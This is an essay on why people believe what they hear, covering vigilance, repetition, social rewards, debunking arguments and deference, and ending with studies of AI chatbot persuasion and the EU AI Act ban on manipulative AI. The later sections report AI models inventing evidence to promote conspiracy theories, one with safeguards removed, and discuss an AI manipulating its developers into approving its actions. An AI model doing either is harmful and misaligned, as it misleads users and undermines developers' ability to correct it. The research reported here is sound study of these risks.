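The reviewer's best example is Mercier's own story of giving twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. He never got the money back. Mercier explains that it is awkward to tell someone to his face that he is a fraud. In about 1850, an American swindler named Samuel Thompson used the same awkwardness to talk people out of their watches. He pretended to be an old acquaintance and asked whether they trusted him. His victims may have been vigilant enough not to fully believe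 him, but they still handed over their watches because they feared a scene. The same fear is one explanation of why Milgram's volunteers obeyed.

### Belief as both gullible and discerning

In *Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the mind automatically believes whatever it takes in, and that a separate process then rejects some of it. On this view, people are neither simply gullible nor simply vigilant. Rejection takes effort, so it often doesn't happen. People mostly make the effort when they expect to disagree. They sensibly revise ordinary beliefs, such as which river is the longest, but resist evidence against beliefs that are central to how they see themselves.

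Much of the evidence for automatic belief comes from experiments that distract people. In 1990, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Uri Hasson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, automatic acceptance disappeared.

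Porot and Mandelbaum cite another of Gilbert's experiments, from 1993, in which participants read a fictional police report and recommended a prison sentence. When participants were distracted, details marked as false in the report still affected the sentences they recommended. Sperber's objection is weaker here because these participants had a reason to know which details were false, although their recommendations affected no real prisoner.

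Repetition also increases belief. In experiments over more than forty years, people have rated statements they had seen before as more likely to be true, even when they knew enough to tell that the statements were false. Repetition even raised ratings for the statement that the Earth is a perfect square, though that doesn't mean anyone came to believe it. But repetition by itself adds no evidence, so vigilant people should ignore it unless hearing something twice is normally a sign that it is true.

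### Beliefs that other people reward

The philosopher Dan Williams offers a third explanation in Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022). People depend on what others think of them, and others judge them partly by their beliefs, so they drift towards beliefs that make them or their group look good or that show their loyalty. A party supporter who believes an absurd story about the rival party may lose nothing by being wrong, because his vote will almost never decide an election, but his friends may drop him if he doubts it. He can believe the story without misjudging his own interests and without anyone having deceived him. The belief may still be false, and acting on it may hurt other people.

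Mercier makes a related distinction between beliefs that guide action and beliefs that people mostly just profess. An employee who has seen his boss shredding documents is usually afraid and keeps quiet, or contacts a journalist anonymously. Someone who has read online about a vast government conspiracy may sincerely believe in it and still tell everyone he meets, as though he were in no danger.

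Porot and Mandelbaum accept that social rewards may influence some beliefs but deny that such rewards can explain belief in general. Most beliefs, such as those about which coffee shops are open, have little to do with any group. And to adopt the beliefs a group rewards, a person first needs accurate beliefs about what the group approves of.

### Findings that would separate the three views

The three views make different predictions about what would happen if experimenters changed one thing at a time.

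| Change | Vigilance | Automatic belief, then rejection | Social reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distract people while they hear a claim that matters to them | They accept less | They accept more | Little change |
| Repeat a dull falsehood that no group cares about | Little change | They believe it more | Little change |
| A group stops rewarding a belief, but its members learn no new facts | Little change | Little change | The belief weakens |

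The evidence on repetition favors Porot and Mandelbaum, while the results on distraction are mixed. Both tests would be more convincing if participants had to act on their answers, for instance by betting their own money, because a questionnaire rating may not reflect what someone would rely on.

Postwar Germany comes close to the last test, though people there also learned much about the Nazis' crimes. After 1945 the state condemned the beliefs it had once rewarded, yet people who had grown up with them were still more likely to hold them fifty years later. This is evidence against the idea that official rewards alone explain those beliefs. But relatives and neighbours may have kept approving of them, especially in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism. To test whether that approval mattered, researchers could compare people who stayed in such towns with people who moved away as young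 adults. The surveys Voigtländer and Voth used recorded where people lived when they answered, but this comparison would also require knowing where they grew up.

Adena and colleagues' results also differ in how well they show whether radio changed people's beliefs or only led them to seek approval. A letter to *Der Stürmer* was a public show of loyalty, so radio could have encouraged people to write one without changing their minds. The effect on the 1930 election is better evidence that radio changed what people thought, because a secret vote could not win anyone approval. The evidence from the March 1933 election is less clear, since the Nazis were already arresting opponents and some voters may have doubted that their ballots were secret.

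The answer affects where to look for the fault when someone believes propaganda. If Mercier is right, the fault most likely lies in the sources available to him, and he needs access to better ones. If Porot and Mandelbaum are right, he may have heard the claim often while distracted, which happens to everyone, and a correction will help only if he has the time and attention to take it in. If Williams is right, neither better sources nor a correction will help much while his friends would think less of him for changing his mind.

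## Oxford and Harvard philosophers, and whether a belief's origin counts against it

An elderly German who still believed what his Nazi schoolteachers had told him about Jews could have learned from Voigtländer and Voth's study that his generation was unusually likely to hold such views. He already had overwhelming evidence that the views were false, so the question is whether learning where they came from would give him a further reason to doubt them. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, asked the same question about his own beliefs in a lecture called *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), though his main example was not political.

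### Cohen's choice of university

In 1961 Cohen could do graduate work in philosophy at either Harvard or Oxford. One of his teachers in Montreal told him that Harvard's W. V. Quine was a far better philosopher than Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no opinion on that and chose Oxford because moving to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether a statement was analytic or synthetic. An analytic truth, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", is true only because of what the words mean. If "All bachelors are bad-tempered" were true, it would be a synthetic truth, because it would depend on more than the meanings of the words. In his second year Cohen read a famous article in which Quine denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but he didn't want to reject the article for that reason either. He worked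 through the arguments, read several of Quine's critics, and decided that Quine was wrong.

He later noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He thought students at each university had heard one side's reasons from people they knew, which made those reasons more persuasive. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected the distinction too.

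Cohen gives no figures, and some students may have gone to Harvard because they already agreed with Quine. His own case is better evidence that studying at a university shapes students' beliefs, because his reason for choosing Oxford had nothing to do with the analytic/synthetic distinction.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by pointing to its origin. A simple one would go like this:

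1. Cohen accepts the distinction because he went to Oxford.
2. Going to Oxford has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound.
3. Nobody should keep a belief that they hold because of something that has no bearing on its truth.
4. So Cohen should give up the distinction.

The third premise is too strong, because irrelevant facts have influenced nearly everything we believe. Someone may believe that the earth is round because she grew up near a good school. As Cohen points out, a person can admit that different parents would have taught him that the earth is flat, and not be troubled by it, because the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming. Cohen was troubled because he couldn't say that Oxford's case for the distinction was better than Harvard's case against it. His own argument therefore compares people's grounds:

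1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can see that their grounds are no better than their rivals' grounds, and that what separates them is upbringing.
4. So those people's beliefs are irrational.

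If Cohen's argument is sound, his own belief in equality is unjustified, and so is much of the world's religious belief. He imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, each realises that she would almost certainly have had the other's faith if they had swapped homes. Cohen was unsure whether the argument was sound, but he couldn't find a mistake in it.

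Cohen considered the reply that each community knows a deeper case for its own view than outsiders do. That explains how intelligent people come to hold opposite beliefs, but it didn't help him justify his own, because he had good reason to think that people at Harvard knew an equally deep case against the analytic/synthetic distinction. The problem also extended beyond religion and politics, where strong feelings might make beliefs suspect anyway. Analytic truth is a technical subject, and people's views on it still depended on where they had studied.

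### Whether origins add anything to disagreement

A belief's origin can also be a point in its favour. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is part of what causes the belief, and it is also a good reason for it. Cohen's time at Oxford doesn't look like a good reason in this way, but Roger White doubts that it gives him any special reason for doubt either. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses his argument, which we can put in three steps:

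1. Learning where a belief came from gives someone a reason to doubt it only if it reveals some other problem, such as disagreement among informed people.
2. The problem in Cohen's case is that informed people at Harvard disagree with him.
3. So the story of how he came to be at Oxford adds nothing to the doubt that he should already have because of their disagreement.

White tests this by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, although Cohen knows that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. No Harvard student then disagrees with Cohen, but White grants that Cohen should still worry. White suggests that this is because Harvard's professors reject the distinction, and clever professors can make even a false view convincing. The worry would then still come from disagreement, but with the professors instead of the students.

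Katia Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator has brainwashed a whole country, a citizen who finds out should doubt what she believes, even though everyone she knows agrees with her.

The same is true of someone who learns that a pill caused her belief. Suppose a woman is certain that otters live in the river near her house, and then discovers that she has taken a pill that makes people certain of this whether or not it is true. None of her neighbours has ever thought about the question, so nobody disagrees with her. She should clearly revise her belief. White could count the pill as another kind of problem that a belief's origin can reveal, but then he would be accepting that the origin can give someone a reason for doubt even when nobody disagrees with her.

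When she learns about the pill, she should go back to what the rest of her evidence supports. The pill would have made her certain whether or not there were otters, so her certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for them. Learning about the pill isn't evidence against them either. If otters live in a third of similar rivers, she should think there is about a one in three chance that they live in this one. If she then sees an otter, she has a good reason to believe in them, even though the pill caused the belief first. But if the pill also makes floating branches look like otters, seeing what looks like an otter is much weaker evidence.

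White's reply works better for Cohen. If everyone at Harvard had agreed with him, he would have had little reason to worry about his choice of university. But the belief's origin still matters. If philosophers at both universities had been evenly divided, Cohen would have faced just as many opponents but had no reason to suspect his education. Because opinion in fact followed the university, he could tell that much of the agreement at Oxford was not independent, which made it weaker evidence. The agreement at Harvard was weaker evidence for the same reason.

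### Independent reasons to think oneself mistaken

Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to explain when a belief's origin should worry us. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. She thinks the data show overwhelmingly that they do, so she buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw a video with hidden images that made them read the data in a particular way. They won't say which half she was in.

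The participant can't reply that the data really were overwhelming and that she was lucky to escape the hidden images, because the data would have seemed overwhelming either way. The experimenter can say that she was lucky. Someone may have secretly influenced her too, but she has no evidence of it, while the participant knows there is a one in two chance that she was influenced.

We can estimate how much confidence the participant should lose. Suppose that before seeing the data she thought pets were as likely to help as not, that people who read the data without interference reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that the hidden images always make people conclude that pets help. If she knew she hadn't seen the images, she could be 90% confident. With a 50% chance that she saw them, she should be about 63% confident. Her confidence should be about 72% if that chance were 30%, and about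 57% if it were 70%.

Vavova's general principle is that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Applied to Cohen, her argument is roughly this:

1. If you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken, you must adjust your confidence to match.
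2. Leaving aside the distinction and the arguments about it, Cohen thinks that Oxford and Harvard are equally good at training philosophers.
3. They lead their students to opposite views, so if there is a fact of the matter, one of them is leading its students into error.
4. So Cohen has good independent reason to think that the error may be his, and he should be less confident.

Cohen would be in a better position if he knew something that favoured Oxford. If Quine had been so charismatic that students believed whatever he said, while Ayer had been dull, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that the error was at Harvard. His reason for suspecting this would not depend on whether the distinction was sound.

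In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply to Cohen that shares his title, Martijn Boot argues that Cohen can keep his confidence. Boot denies Cohen's third premise, because people who have thought hard about a belief normally think their reasons are better than their rivals'. He also distinguishes what first produced a belief from what now sustains it. Cohen first acquired the belief because he was at Oxford, but he kept it because he had studied Quine's arguments and found them weak. People sometimes abandon beliefs they grew up with after reflection, as David Hume did when he gave up his Presbyterian faith.

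The woman with the puppy shows why this isn't enough. She has also thought about her reasons, but the hidden images may have affected her thinking about them. Boot himself accepts that upbringing influences how people reflect, and concludes that it would be irrational to hold such a belief with no doubt at all. That is close to what Vavova asks of Cohen.

People who changed their minds could give Cohen better evidence than his own reflection. Suppose that education has a large effect on what philosophers conclude and the truth has a small one, as in these invented figures:

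| Share who accept the distinction | If it is sound | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford graduates | 90% | 70% |
| Harvard graduates | 30% | 10% |

An Oxford graduate is then only about 1.3 times as likely to accept the distinction if it is sound as if it is not, while a Harvard graduate is 3 times as likely. Cohen should give the most weight to the opinions of people who disagree with their own teachers, whichever side they take.

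### Objections to Vavova's principle

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief could count themselves lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova answers that this would let people ignore almost any evidence that they had gone wrong. For example, a man who learns that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine could also call himself lucky, even though the capital is Augusta.

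Another objection is that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. Jurors may disagree about a hard case without any of them being irrational. But Cohen could have reasoned well and still be wrong. Vavova adds that even if reasonable people can use different standards, a person can find out that he has failed to meet his own.

White worries that such principles lead to skepticism. If we needed independent grounds for trusting our own reasoning, we could never rule out that we were brains in vats, because everything we might appeal to would also be in doubt. Vavova avoids this problem by asking people to revise their beliefs only when they have positive reason to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of being a brain in a vat is not such a reason.

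This creates a difficulty with people whose beliefs all rest on one source. Vavova imagines that everything Cohen believes depends on the distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by, so her principle doesn't require him to revise. A cult member who trusted only his leader's word wouldn't have to revise either, while someone with a few other sources would have to doubt the leader. The most isolated follower would then have the least reason to revise his beliefs. Vavova could reply that real people are never quite that isolated. Even a devoted member knows how to count, remembers his life before he joined, and has heard of other leaders whose followers were just as certain. But the principle becomes weaker as a group gains more control over what its members know.

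### Levy's defence of deference

Cohen said that having studied at Oxford was no reason to accept what Oxford's philosophers believed. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that deferring to people we trust is a rational response to evidence. Philosophers call this kind of evidence higher-order because it concerns how reliable other evidence is and how people have responded to it. In a standard example, friends are dividing a restaurant bill, and one calculates each share in her head as $43 while another gets $45. Each now has a reason to be less sure of her answer, even though neither has found a mistake in her arithmetic. If most of the table agrees with one of them, the other has even more reason for doubt.

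Neil Levy wants to explain why people reject climate science, vaccines or evolution when they could easily find out what the experts think. He had started writing a book that blamed irrationality, but changed his mind during the COVID-19 lockdowns. He now thinks people on both sides form their beliefs in much the same way, by relying on sources who seem to know the subject and share their values. Some of those sources are unreliable, and he compares the people they mislead to a traveller who reads a map from the tourist office correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

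Levy therefore wants to clean up what he calls a polluted environment, for example by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts. His view resembles Mercier's defence of people whose only fault is having poor sources.

But the comparison with the map is too generous to many people who reject climate science. Levy excuses the traveller only if he has no grounds to suspect tampering, and these people know that nearly all climate scientists disagree with them. They are more like a traveller whose map does not match the street signs. Levy could reply that they also have reasons to distrust the scientists, whom they see as political opponents. That may make their mistake understandable, but they could still check which sources have been right before on non-political questions.

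Levy's view doesn't free Cohen from doubt either. Cohen may have been right to defer to his teachers in his first year, when he knew little else. But once he learned that equally expert people at Harvard disagreed, their opinion was higher-order evidence too. The woman who took the pill is in a different position because she wasn't deferring to anyone, and the pill gave her no evidence about otters.

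### Whether nudges give reasons

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that is meant to steer people towards one option. For example, employees save more for retirement if their employer sets a higher contribution as the default, because people tend to accept the default. Critics say nudges manipulate people by bypassing their reason. Levy replies that a nudge is usually an implicit recommendation, so an employee who accepts the default is taking advice from someone who probably knows more about pensions than she does.

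The philosopher John Doris raises a case that is harder for Levy to explain. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, although most places draw lots to decide the order, so being first is no reason to vote for anyone. Levy would say that voters treat the top place as a recommendation, which is misleading evidence but still evidence. That is plausible for voters who don't know about the lots, because people often do put the best option first on a list, but it would not excuse voters who know. To test this, researchers could run a mock election and tell a random half of the voters that officials drew lots for the order. If the advantage disappeared among those voters, Levy's explanation would look right, and if it stayed the same, Doris's would.

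Even if every nudge gives people a reason, some nudges may still be manipulative. The altered map also gave the traveller a reason to turn left. On Klenk's account, manipulation depends on whether the influencer chose the means in order to reveal reasons. By that test, an employer who sets a high default because he thinks it is good advice isn't manipulating his employees, but one who chooses a default pension fund because it pays him a commission is, even though his employees have the same reason to trust him.

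### Whether an evolved tendency is a reliable one

Levy thinks deference is both rational and adaptive, but he denies that being adaptive is what makes it rational. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and false beliefs can do that. The fact that selection has not removed our tendency to defer to others therefore doesn't show that the tendency is reliable.

Suppose the elders of a village teach that every unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous, when only one in five is. A safe mushroom benefits the person who eats it by 1 unit, and a poisonous one harms them by 100. Eating an unfamiliar mushroom then does an average of 19.2 units of harm (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1). Villagers who believe the elders do much better than those who experiment, even though the elders are wrong about four mushrooms in five.

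Selection can even make copying less reliable. In Rogers's snerdwump example, copiers are right 95% of the time while they are rare, but only 75% of the time once copying has spread as far as it will go, which is still better than guessing.

Distrusting every evolved tendency would be just as hasty. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true, but true beliefs are often useful. Someone who believes what her neighbours tell her about where to find water will survive only if they are usually right. By Vavova's principle, the fact that a tendency evolved gives us reason to revise the beliefs it produces only if we also have independent reason to think it leads to error on the question at hand.

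One way to look for such a reason is to ask whether the belief would have helped people even if it were false. Directions to a waterhole help only if they are accurate. A belief about which spirit sent the drought could have helped people stay on good terms with their neighbours whether or not it was true, so the neighbours' agreement is poor evidence for it.

### Beliefs one would endorse in advance

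Another approach is to ask whether a person would have approved beforehand of a change in her beliefs. It starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which holds that people should endorse their own future opinions. For probabilities, this means someone's confidence now should equal the average confidence she expects to have later. If she thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% sure of rain, she should be 60% sure today.

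The AI researcher Abram Demski discusses the principle and its exceptions in *Legitimate Deliberation*. People forget, so they shouldn't defer to what they will think in a year about yesterday's lunch. They also shouldn't defer to what they will think when drunk, exhausted or dreaming. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk. Demski uses "legitimacy" for the standard we try to meet when we endorse a way of forming beliefs, and accepts that we can be wrong about what meets it.

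Demski asks how to build AI systems that people can correct. A system that endorsed all its future beliefs would accept any correction it expected from its developers. But if it could manipulate the developers into approving of its actions, it would treat their approval as a good reason too. Demski therefore wants such systems to endorse only beliefs they would reach legitimately, which excludes beliefs based on feedback from people they have manipulated.

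By this test, a change of belief is legitimate if the person would have endorsed it beforehand, knowing how it would come about. The belief produced by the otter pill fails, as it should, because nobody who understood what the pill did would trust that belief. The test also helps show what was wrong in Cohen's case. Suppose that in 1961 he was 50% confident in the distinction, and knew that Oxford would make him 90% confident and Harvard 10%. If he was equally likely to go to either, his average future confidence was 50%, as the reflection principle requires. But once he bought his ticket to England, the principle would have required him to be 90% confident, before he had heard a single argument. Buying a ticket isn't evidence about analytic truth, so he could not have endorsed the opinion he was going to have.

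A predictable change of belief isn't always a bad sign. A student who knows that a mathematics course will convince her of a theorem can reasonably believe it now, because any competent course would convince her of it. Cohen's problem was that an equally competent university would have convinced him of the opposite.

In reality he didn't know this in 1961, and he would probably have endorsed in advance whatever conclusions Oxford's careful teaching led him to. The change in his beliefs would then have passed the test, even though he later had good reason to question it. Deceit causes the same problem. Nobody would agree in advance to believe a lie, but most people would agree to believe their doctor. A patient whose doctor is lying can apply the test correctly only if she already knows about the lie, which is what she needs to find out.

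The test can also reject good changes. A committed believer may reject in advance any conclusion he would reach by reading his opponents, even if their arguments are sound. Asking him to endorse methods instead of conclusions helps only if he doesn't think his opponents' methods are tricks. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* objects that people have conflicting ideas of what is legitimate, which could lead them to different conclusions. Demski lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, such as surviving attempts to disprove it, and doubts that a simple theory will cover them all. Demski also warns against simply looking for whatever people would endorse most, because that would probably turn up things they endorse only because their judgment is flawed.

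This test is especially hard to apply to children, because they have few settled opinions from which to judge the education they are about to receive. Cohen learned his egalitarianism at home, from the same people who taught him how to argue about politics. He had no earlier standards by which to judge what they taught him. He could ask only as an adult whether he would have accepted their lessons, and by then those lessons had partly shaped his judgment.

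## Chatbots that change people's minds, and the European ban on manipulative AI

Cohen's teachers at Oxford had years to shape his opinions, but in recent experiments, chatbots have moved people's political opinions by an average of about nine points on a 100-point scale in conversations of about nine minutes. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Researchers can give thousands of people the same chatbot while varying its instructions, so they can test what changes minds far more precisely than anyone could with radio or schooling.

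### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

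The researchers then varied the models and their instructions.

| Change | Effect without it | Extra effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more draft replies (freely available models) | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
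| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

Tailoring arguments to what the AI knew about each person hardly made it more persuasive, though many people had feared it would. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. The most effective conversations were full of information, and each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

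Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When a recent version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining everything that worked would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed, but that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

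The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it didn't become more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

### Competing with debaters and fundraisers

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with people who had good reason to try hard. In most groups, the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

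| Persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters took a minute and a half to type a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write short messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

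Participants could barely tell when the claims were wrong. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Mercier thinks people are good at judging arguments, but his examples are puzzles whose solutions people can follow for themselves. A participant who reads 37 claims about immigration in a quarter of an hour can't check them that way.

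Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a given person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, they are applying to chatbots a rule that works better for human speakers. Someone who can produce dozens of relevant facts from memory has usually studied the subject, but a language model can produce dozens of claims just as fast when many are false.

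Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had faded from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. But a chatbot's influence may not have time to fade if someone talks with it every day.

The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on donations when people discussed the decision with an AI adviser, although participants rated the AI as more convincing and trustworthy than a human adviser. The results may differ because Hackenburg's model had instructions to raise money, while an adviser may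 encourage some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the average unchanged.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. This could mean that people respond to the truth, or only to a fluent argument. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested which it was by having models argue for and against conspiracy theories.

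Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, with the side chosen at random. An automated fact-checker classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
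| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

On average, then, people moved about as far towards false theories as away from them unless something kept the model truthful. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to stay truthful without being told to. Although the researchers allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against a false theory when told to argue for it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

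Very large changes of mind were a little more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, which was usually the correct side, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If both kinds of conversation are equally common, someone who moved that far has about a 70% chance of having talked with the model that argued against the theory. Smaller changes are almost no evidence of which side was right.

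Telling GPT-4o to be accurate worked partly because it then sometimes refused to promote the theory. Even when it complied, it was less persuasive than before. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

The people the model misled could still respond to evidence. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Someone misled by a chatbot outside a laboratory may never get such a correction.

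People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the four newer models, arguing against a theory reduced the share of participants willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that share by at most about 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation, but the posts were imaginary, so nobody's reputation was at risk.

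### Taking moral advice from a machine

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas was as persuasive as human advice, even though participants rated the human advisers as more trustworthy. In the paper's other studies, the AI's past performance made no difference to its influence. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without any, though absurd reasons may have put people off. Participants seem to have checked the advice for obvious nonsense without considering how reliable the adviser had been.

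*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's experiment to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some of the 165 participants joined a video call on which six confederates gave answers that went against common moral views. Others heard the same answers in recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, with or without a sentence or two of reasoning. The researchers report that the supposed AI had about as much influence as the six people when it gave reasons, and less when it did not.

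On the video call, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately. With the AI that gave reasons, 2.6% did. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the group's influence looks mostly normative (people conformed to meet others' expectations) and the AI's mostly informational (people took its answers as evidence of what was true).

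The comparison of how much influence each had is less reliable, because Venerina and colleagues scored people as more conformist the closer their answers were to a baseline. They say this baseline came from a control group that heard nobody else's answers, so being close to it should mean that a person resisted the pressure. The gap between spoken and written answers is the more useful result because it does not depend on this score. Their finding that reasons increased the AI's influence also conflicts with Landes's, although a recorded voice and a real chatbot may affect people differently.

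### When AI agents join the group

People will increasingly meet AI systems as members of groups as well as in private conversations. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 developed a shared way of describing an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired and each described the figure, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Some members were AI agents, programs that took part on their own, and nobody knew which partners were human.

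| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the group to agree, apparently by adopting the humans' way of talking, and the group settled on lifelike descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With more agents, the humans and agents favored different descriptions, and agreement fell. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, the humans adopted the agents' language, and the final descriptions were about triangles and squares. These humans were less satisfied with the result, even though they had helped to produce it.

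The 12.5% condition had only three agents and the 75% condition only six humans, so each condition seems to have included only one group. Chance events early in a group's history could explain some of the differences. But Chen and colleagues also found a plausible cause. The agents all ran on the same model, so they began with similar descriptions, and they revised those descriptions less than the humans revised theirs. When the researchers used a weaker model that was less consistent from round to round, the humans mostly agreed among themselves again.

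Adopting the most common description makes sense in this game, because the aim is to match your partner and there is no correct description. The same habit would be dangerous on a question of fact. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, and 18 copies of it always give the same answer. Someone who starts out undecided between two answers should put the odds that the copies are right at 7 to 3. If she mistakes them for 18 independent judges, she will put the odds at more than four million to one.

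### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulative AI, but changing somebody's mind is not enough to break the law. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. It covers selling an AI system, putting it into service or using it, and it requires all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work without people being aware of them, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
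2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The system must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
3. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Persuasion is lawful if it is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to choose, even if it appeals to their emotions. The Commission agrees with Klenk that a system can be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be. It may, for instance, have picked up manipulative techniques in training. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends partly on how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone.

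Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would mainly delay and simplify other duties under the Act and would leave this ban unchanged.

One participant in Costello's second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued that it does and supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence in the claim rose from 49 to 99. The experiment took place in the United States, but suppose that a company offered the same chatbot to Europeans.

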